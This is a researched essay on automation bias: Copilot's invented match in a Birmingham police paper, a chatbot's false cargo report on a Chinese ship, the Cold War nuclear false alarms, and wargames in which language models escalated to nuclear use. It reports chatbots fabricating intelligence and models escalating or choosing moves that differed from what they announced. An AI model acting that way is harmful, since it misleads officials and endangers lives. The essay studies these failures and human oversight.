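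The police might well have recommended a ban even without the chatbot. They had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves", and Dutch officers had told them they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again. By 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit had already told the Home Office that a ban was the likely outcome. But nobody has published the date of the Copilot search, so the search could have influenced the police before they wrote anything down. Cooke thought the letter's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, though officers did not repeat them aloud on 16 October.

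He and the committee both blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment on stereotypes suggests that this bias can coexist with over-trust in a chatbot. An officer who already thinks certain supporters are dangerous has little reason to question a search result that makes them sound dangerous, and a chatbot can supply such results quickly.

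If the false claims affected the outcome, they most likely did so at the safety group's meeting on 24 October. The group's chair had called the meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and had asked the police for robust evidence. The group kept the ban. The committee thought the group had failed to challenge the police properly, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

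The errors also spread beyond the group. One officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its main messages for the media from the paper. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs in December that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. At the same hearing he quoted at length from a Dutch government report that contradicted that intelligence.

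### Six weeks to trace one sentence

On 1 December MPs asked Guildford, the head of one of England's larger police forces, where the sentence about the West Ham match had come from. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. At a second appearance before Parliament on 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. On 12 January, six weeks after the first appearance, he wrote to apologise and say that the source was in fact Copilot.

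According to the Home Affairs Committee, staff had used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell Guildford or his assistant chief constable. By 6 January others in the force knew, but nobody had told Guildford. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him directly about AI in December and he had five weeks to find out.

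A police force can lose track of its sources without any AI. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police by video on 1 October did not record the meeting. He turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away, and the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said. He could still remember having the conversation, though, while someone who reads "West Ham United" in a colleague's draft has no memory to check it against.

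The chatbot was only one reason Guildford lost his job. The Journal's *UK's West Midlands Police admits ‘mistakes made’* reported that after Cooke's letter, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs she had lost confidence in him. He retired soon afterwards. The police complaints watchdog began investigating how officers had gathered and presented the information. In September 2026 the inspectorate called on the government to review public safety arrangements for events in general, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

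In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model. The fake references did more harm than missing ones would have done, because a reader who sees a gap may ask about it, but few people look up a reference that seems complete.

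### The ship and its cargo

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story of the Chinese ship for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

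The analyst who wrote the report worked for Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

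The error arose in the analysis, but the formatting made it dangerous. Formatting is usually a safe job to give a chatbot because mistakes such as misplaced headings are easy to see. If the analyst had pasted the chatbot's answer into an email, readers would probably have recognised where it came from and asked what it was based on, but in the usual layout it looked like any other piece of intelligence.

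Mixing public and secret sources also made the claim harder to check. An official who doubts a report based on one intercepted message can ask to see the message. When software has merged a manifest, web pages and intercepts into one conclusion, there may be no single item that supports it. Checking it then requires repeating the analysis, with clearance to see the secret parts, which is much more work than looking up a football match.

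The claim may have been easier to believe because the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear programme, and many officers would have been looking for something like a ship full of nuclear parts. That is a guess about their state of mind, but the crew of the Vincennes seem to have made a similar mistake when they took an airliner for an attacking fighter.

### How close the boarding came

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that four people described the episode and the preparations for an interception to CNN. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong.

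One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The officials were in a position to know whether the report was false, but the claim about war is one person's opinion. An armed boarding could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, but China might only have protested furiously.

### What nobody outside knows

CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. American defence staff can officially use several, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, through a platform called genai.mil, according to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026). Since the tool drew on secret intercepts, it seems more likely to have been on a classified network than a public website. But an internal tool may be wrong about as often as a commercial one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are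 mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying either, so it is hard to be sure that the chatbot's mistake was a hallucination, as people have described it. If the ship carried rice, the chatbot made something up. But if it carried industrial goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as certain vacuum pumps, the chatbot drew a bad inference that a hurried human analyst might also have drawn.

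The biggest gap is how the error came to light. The published accounts agree that officials looked at the report again shortly before the operation, but not on why. The rules may have required a review before any boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though very late, or one person may have become suspicious. Only the military can say which happened, and the answer matters a great deal for whether the next false report would be caught.

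The whole account still rests on CNN's anonymous sources. The many later articles mostly retell CNN's story and add no independent confirmation. A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the account. In a statement to the Spanish news agency Europa Press, carried in Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026), the official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to rigorous verification. On the same day, President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news, but he did not say whether this story was the reason.

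China's government had not commented when the story broke. Two days later, an article in the state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), quoted Chinese scholars but no official who could say whether Beijing had known about the planned boarding.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Although all three hold senior posts on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, their letter cites only public reports and refers to "potential" hallucination, so it does not independently confirm those reports. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry.

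### What stopped each error, and how late

| | Birmingham police paper | Chinese ship report |
|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the error | Journalists, MPs and inspectors | Officials inside the military |
| What they compared it with | Dutch police accounts, public records and staff interviews | The underlying intelligence |
| What had already happened | The match was over and the supporters had missed it | Aircraft were in the air but nobody had boarded |
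| When the chatbot's role became known | About eleven weeks after the police wrote the paper | Shortly before the planned boarding |

People found both errors by checking the documents against their supposed sources. Reading the documents more carefully would not have been enough, because a fabricated match and a misidentified cargo can both be consistent with the rest of a report. The safety group in Birmingham had little besides the police paper. It could have asked the Dutch police or read the Dutch reports, as journalists and MPs later did, but it would first have had to distrust its own police force.

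The military caught its error before doing any irreversible harm, perhaps partly because the stakes were high. Boarding a foreign ship is unusual, and there is an obvious last moment to call it off. Ticket bans and most other official decisions have no such moment. Even when there is one, relying on it would be unwise, because officials who have already sent up aircraft have little time left and a strong incentive to believe they were right to do so.

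Somebody caught the errors in both cases, so they can't show how often this happens. One of CNN's sources said such hallucinations were not an isolated incident in the intelligence services, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of the story. Several said that younger analysts are more likely to trust these tools without enough questioning because they are used to them. Older officials complained that AI had pressured analysts to produce reports faster. These are impressions, and the criticism of younger analysts may partly reflect a view of younger colleagues that is common in most professions. But *US military AI blunder*, from Hindustan Times, notes that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying the output.

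Most intelligence reports never lead to an operation, so they don't get the final check that would come before one. A false report can stay in the files for years, and a chatbot that searches those files can later present its claim as something the government already knows. An analyst who finds the claim in both the report and the chatbot's answer may mistake them for two independent sources.

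## Nuclear warning and crisis advice

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to look at the underlying intelligence, but an American president warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have only minutes. In the late 1970s Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, estimated three to seven minutes. Warning computers wrongly reported attacks on the United States in 1979 and 1980 and on the Soviet Union in 1983, and each time people recognised the error. None of those computers ran AI in the modern sense, but researchers have since put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises.

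### 1979: a test scenario on the live screens

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, gathers data from satellites and radars and sends its assessment to other command centres. On 9 November 1979 its screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. Staff had been running software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The press reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

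NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The other command centres were better placed because they also received some data directly from the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the events in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the warning didn't match the sensor data. The satellites that detect launches were working normally and showed none, and the radars detected no submarine missiles. A senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre called an emergency conference, whose participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

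By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's flying command post, without him on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but The Harvard Crimson reported that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos received an alert. Perhaps Brown did not count a preliminary warning to crews as a higher alert. He was also reassuring a president who would soon have to answer the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had complained that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

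Brown concluded that the system let human judgement "override computer mistakes". It did in this case, but only because the satellite and radar data reached people by a route that bypassed NORAD's faulty display. If they had only had that display, they would have had nothing to check it against.

### 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the circuits worked. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the events of the night of 3 June from declassified accounts, which disagree on some details.

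| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC reportedly phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2.27 | | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2.28–2.29 | SAC: clear | NORAD gave the all-clear, and crews switched off but stayed aboard |
| 2.31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2.37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
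| 2.39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, already landed | The Pentagon called a routine conference |
| 2.40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2.49 | | The Pentagon called a more serious threat conference |
| 2.51 | | The Pacific Command's flying command post took off |
| 2.54 | | NORAD formally reported no attack |
| 2.57–2.58 | | The conference and SAC's alert ended |

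Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this failure was nearly obvious. Different screens gave different numbers, and one showed 220 nuclear explosions, though nobody had noticed any. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and officers could see some of that data themselves, but they still took 33 minutes to close the incident.

According to a Senate report, the Pentagon called the threat conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous because, by the report's own account, all the command posts were already convinced that the data were wrong. He thinks the officers were following checklists that had no step for distrusting the machine, and did not feel free to add one. If he is right, their organisation over-trusted the display even though the officers did not.

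Three days later, while NORAD was running the same computer to reproduce the fault, the screens showed about 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Within four minutes, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

SAC's caution has some merit. Crews can switch an engine off again, so even a small chance of a real attack may justify starting it. But the other side may be watching, and journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond with one of theirs. An American defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

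Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead people again but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, according to Time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less sure, pointing out that nervous officials might have launched the bombers if the same false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, expected new message formats and error checks to prevent this fault from recurring. These changes could not rule out unrelated faults, as Brown had warned.

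(A phone call once woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with the news that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was a minute from phoning Carter when a third told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979. Podvig links the famous call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.)

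### 1983: what Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The timing made an attack easier to believe. Soviet leaders were worried about American plans to put new missiles in Europe and about a forthcoming NATO exercise in using tactical nuclear weapons (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*).

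Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. People often remember this as a triumph of instinct over the machine, but he had specific reasons:

- Five missiles were too few. A country that starts a nuclear war has every reason to destroy as many of the enemy's weapons as it can in the first strike.
- The satellite system was new. It had entered service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready, and Petrov, a software engineer, spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).
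- Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

Radar could pick up a missile only some minutes after a satellite detected the launch, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence against an attack at first, but strong evidence a quarter of an hour later.

Petrov's trust was calibrated in the sense used earlier, because he doubted a particular system, in a particular state, when it gave a particular output. An officer who knew nothing about the software would have lacked one of his reasons for doubt, and Petrov himself would have lacked another if the screen had shown 500 missiles. It would be unwise to rely on the next duty officer having helped program the system, as Petrov had.

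The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, although some accounts say that Petrov kept this one from his superiors. At least three more headquarters would have assessed it. Soviet forces at the time also planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on their own soil, not on a satellite warning alone. So Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly, though he could not have known how his superiors would react if he had confirmed the attack.

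### What an alarm is worth

In peacetime a nuclear alarm is almost certainly false, even if the warning system is very good. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million days, the results would be:

| | Days with an alarm | Days without an alarm | All days |
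|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,099 alarms, 99 are real, so an alarm means an attack about 1% of the time. As with Patriot in Iraq, real attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

The Harvard Crimson counted 148 conferences about possible attacks on the United States between January 1979 and June 1980, and five more at a more serious level. None of the 153 was prompted by an actual attack. One of the five began when a radar misidentified an orbiting rocket as a missile.

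Long reliable service makes the 1% figure hard to believe, because people naturally judge the system by how often it has been right. This one is right on 99.9% of days, but on nearly all of those days it correctly showed nothing. An officer facing an alarm needs to know how often alarms are correct, which that record doesn't measure. Drills can make the figure even harder to believe, because they usually simulate real attacks rather than false alarms.

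Even if engineers cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, or about one every 27 years, only about 9% of alarms would mean an attack. Many officers would serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm. When an alarm did come, it would seem more credible than it was, and they would have no practice in doubting it. Frequent false alarms, on the other hand, can make people complacent. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

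A second sensor is far more useful. If an independent system with the same error rates is added to the original, and both report an attack on the same day, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 91%. If the second system is working and reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the silent radars and satellites mattered so much in all three cases. But the calculation works only if the two systems are independent. In June 1980 the screens at SAC and the Pentagon both showed missiles because both received their numbers from NORAD's computer, so the second screen gave no further evidence of an attack.

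The answer also depends heavily on the starting chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000 on a given day, the original alarm would be real about half the time. A duty officer in September 1983 had more reason to take an alarm seriously than one in a quiet year, but also more reason to want a second source, because a mistake was more likely to start a war.

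### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders use sensors to find out whether missiles are flying, which is a fairly narrow question. In a crisis they also ask what the other side intends and how to respond, and staff can now put these questions to a chatbot.

The first notable tests date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The instructions partly determined how aggressive the models were. Asking a model to state a team's actions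 directly gave different results from asking it to simulate the team's discussion, and the simulated players hardly argued with each other. The models also couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences.

The fullest recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in games where two models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

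The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta has a much larger army. Each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move. Then each announces what it intends to do and secretly chooses its actual move, which can be different. They choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

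Whichever side chose the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side won outright if its lead became large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won. Nine games ran for up to 40 turns with no other deadline, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. At the nuclear levels, there was also a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

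Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and that 76% of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, such as strikes on cities. The next table gives the figures by model. Each model filled 14 places in the tournament, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
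|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 picked a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

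GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In the open-ended games, it was so restrained that rival models exploited it, and it lost all four games against them. With deadlines, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight games. A headquarters that had tested it only in exercises without deadlines would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser. Trust based on those exercises would have been badly misplaced under a deadline, when a leader would most want quick advice.

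### How far to believe the simulation

The 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use. Payne counts everything on his scale from the first tactical strike upwards, and the scale ranks threatening to destroy cities above a tactical strike. A model that only threatened cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne notes that states made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no one used a nuclear weapon later in them, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still high.

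A more serious problem is that the rules reward escalation. The side that makes the more aggressive move gains territory, and an all-out attack counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch in the same turn. A side that launches alone can win, whereas in a real nuclear war the victim's surviving submarines would fire back. All 21 games had a winner. A model that escalates may just be playing the game well, and the models' comments about their territorial lead show that they were tracking it.

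The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". That was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Another scenario mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered". The models also received descriptions of the characters they played. Beta's leader was described as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model playing Beta that called its unpredictability a strategic asset may have been following that description.

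Payne answers part of this criticism. Each of the three models played both states, and they behaved quite differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between the models. But the instructions could explain why all three used nuclear weapons so often. To find out, somebody would have to rerun the games with neutral wording and with rules under which a state that launches a nuclear war always loses.

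The deadline effect has a similar weakness, which Payne acknowledges. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, and two of them involved a threat to the nation's or the regime's survival. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to that threat as much as to the deadline. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. No people played the game for comparison. Officers given the same prompts and scoring might also have used nuclear weapons, because they would know that nobody dies in a game.

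A still larger gap for over-trust is that these studies show what models choose or advise, not whether leaders would follow it. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, so they had nobody to persuade. The experiments with aircraft suggest that deference varies a good deal with training and skill, but identifying a wing shape is very different from deciding whether to answer an attack. A direct test would have experienced officials play a crisis game with an AI adviser that recommended escalation when the evidence pointed the other way, and compare their decisions with those of officials who had no adviser. It would also have to vary the deadline, because a leader with five minutes can hardly check a page of fluent strategic argument.

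### What governments have promised

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and public commitments are consistent with this. By 2023 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, had said that AI should not be "in the loop" or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In October 2026 Keating said that nearly everyone still accepts having a human in the loop on the decision to launch, and cited the 2024 statement as an expression of this view.

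The agreement is worth having because it rules out the most alarming arrangement, which states have some reasons to adopt. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when a machine backs it, since leaders then have less chance to back down. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed or cut off the leadership. If contact was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few people in a deep bunker could send the launch orders.

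Perimeter also shows how little the phrase "human control" guarantees. The people in its bunker would have relied on the system for their information, with nobody left to ask. The 2024 statement covers who may launch, but a leader with sole authority to launch can still act on a machine's mistake. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began in the information on which people would have based the decision to launch.

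Podvig points out that computers already process the information behind any nuclear decision, whether or not anyone calls this AI. He asks readers to imagine the events of June 1980 with an assessment by a sophisticated AI on the screen instead of a row of digits. In this scenario, the duty officer phones NORAD to ask whether the assessment is right, and NORAD doesn't know how the software reached it either.

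In 1980, the officers could check NORAD's missile count against the satellite and radar data because these were on separate displays. An AI that combined all the sensors into a single estimate might well be more accurate on an average day, but it would remove that check. A false alarm might then look like a plausible attack, with a realistic size and supporting reasons, rather than a string of twos that contradicted the next screen.

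The promise also does not cover intelligence analysis, crisis advice or conventional operations such as boarding a ship, although such operations could bring two nuclear powers to the point where a warning screen matters. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford and worked on both of the 2024 studies, told Keating that there had always been intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from.

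A commitment about AI in nuclear warning would have to be more technical than one about launching. It might require that at least one sensor's data reach the duty officer without passing through any AI, as the satellite and radar data reached SAC and the Pentagon in 1979. Neither Blinken's remark nor the reported agreement between Biden and Xi is that specific.

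## Rules that require a person to approve the machine's output

The usual answer to worries about AI in benefit offices or air strikes is to have a person approve the machine's recommendations. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and governments have made similar promises about less drastic decisions. But an organisation can fully comply with such a rule and still let most errors through. For example, an officer spent only about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, yet this counted formally as human approval.

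### What a reviewer needs

To catch a machine's errors, a reviewer needs time to check, information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no reason to fear refusing. Time, information and the ability to challenge a recommendation all came up at a congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, all from research institutes, human rights groups or a university, and none representing the Pentagon or a company that sells it software.

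Having plenty of time, skill or knowledge doesn't make up for lacking independent information or the authority to overrule the machine. The officers of the Royal Majesty had an hour between position checks, but they copied each position from the faulty receiver, so more time would not have helped. The West Point cadets' skill at recognising aircraft would not help someone who sees only a name and a score. The Australian home-care assessors may know an elderly person's needs well, but they have no authority to correct the software.

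Reviewers' fear of refusing is the hardest obstacle to see from outside. Approving may take one click, while refusing may mean writing a justification and arguing with a superior. Reviewers can also blame the software if they approve a wrong recommendation, but have only their own judgement to point to if they reject a right one. They can learn that agreeing is easier without anyone ordering them to agree.

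### Dividing the day by the number of cases

Time per case is the easiest condition to check, because anyone who knows the number of cases and reviewers can work it out. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts, for example, have a total of 4,800 minutes a day to divide among their cases.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Reviewers needed for a ten-minute check of each |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 10 minutes | 10 |
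| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 21 |
| 10,000 | 29 seconds | 209 |

A new version of the software could raise the number of recommendations from 1,000 to 10,000 overnight, but no office can train another 188 reviewers that quickly. The figure of 188 assumes that reviewers take no lunch breaks and attend no meetings.

Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that a ten-minute check catches nine errors in ten. On a day with 10,000 recommendations, 500 are wrong. If the reviewers check 480 properly and approve the rest unchecked, they catch about 22 errors. If one error in ten is obvious, glancing at all 10,000 would catch 50, but 450 would still get through. Checking 480 properly does let the office estimate how often the software is wrong. To let only a handful of errors through with the same staff, the office would have to limit the software to 480 recommendations a day. About two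 errors would then get through, but the office would lose most of the speed it gained from the software.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, concludes from the pace of the American strikes on Iran that staff had "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". That is true only if one person approves every strike on the day it takes place. If ten reviewers were working at any one time, each could spend more than 14 minutes on a target. The figure fits the commander who gives final approval better than the analysts below him, because he can't divide his decisions among ten people.

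ARI, an American policy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might be enough to stop a weapon from hitting a bus that the operator can see on a video feed. But it is far too short to look anything up, and it is only a quarter of the time Lavender's reviewers had. The exemption would presumably cover crews like the one that shot down the Tornado, though five seconds wouldn't have helped them much.

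### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses claims for public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

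The Act therefore addresses reviewers' skill and authority but sets no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't require a source of information separate from the machine, or protect reviewers who often reject its output. Awareness of automation bias may help, as a warning did in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment. But a Dutch caseworker who knew about the bias still wouldn't have known why the system had flagged a family.

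The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of Lavender or Maven would not have to meet any of these requirements. The Act might not cover a European Robodebt either, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, and Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 fits that description. The Dutch risk model would be much more likely to count as AI because it learned from past cases.

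None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They attribute this gap to a "flawed presumption" that such software preserves human judgement because it doesn't itself use force. They argue that the software narrows the choice before a person gets involved.

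If this reading of the directive's scope is right, it covers a drone that picks its own target but not software that gives an officer a thousand targets to approve. The approval step is in effect why such software is left out, since the drafters could assume that a person would catch its mistakes.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. One person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack in which AI helped choose the target. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage, and the software would keep a readable record of its reasoning.

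Careful review would again require a lot of staff time. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes at each of three stages would take 500 working hours, and the memo proposes neither a limit on targets nor a minimum number of staff. Naming an accountable person may also change little, since reminders of responsibility made no difference in the hiring experiment. But a reminder in an experiment is a much weaker incentive than a possible court martial, and an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

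The Pentagon has said that it wants to change the directive, but not whether it would tighten or loosen the rules. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst observed that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran, and gave mine-hunting craft and missile interceptors as examples. Those examples support less human control, or at least faster action, so an update could loosen the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version.

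The Pentagon already has a strict rule for AI output in software development. Since 8 September 2026, its software teams have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, review and test it about as rigorously as code written by people, and have a person approve any change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also record which models they used. A similar rule for intelligence would have required the analyst to disclose the use of a chatbot in the report on the Chinese ship. Code is easier to check, however, because programmers can run it on a test machine before anyone depends on it, while nobody can test a strike beforehand.

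### What states have promised each other

According to *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), two international texts also refer to automation bias: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and a draft by a United Nations expert group. The declaration asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to the bias. It isn't legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states provide the training.

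The UN group drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) works under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so even the parts on which members agree are provisional. The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In its comments on the draft, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban on some of these weapons, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

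Like the American directive, that description doesn't cover software that identifies and selects a target but waits for an officer to approve the strike, even if he approves every one. A treaty based on that description could set strict rules for autonomous weapons and still not cover a case like Lavender.

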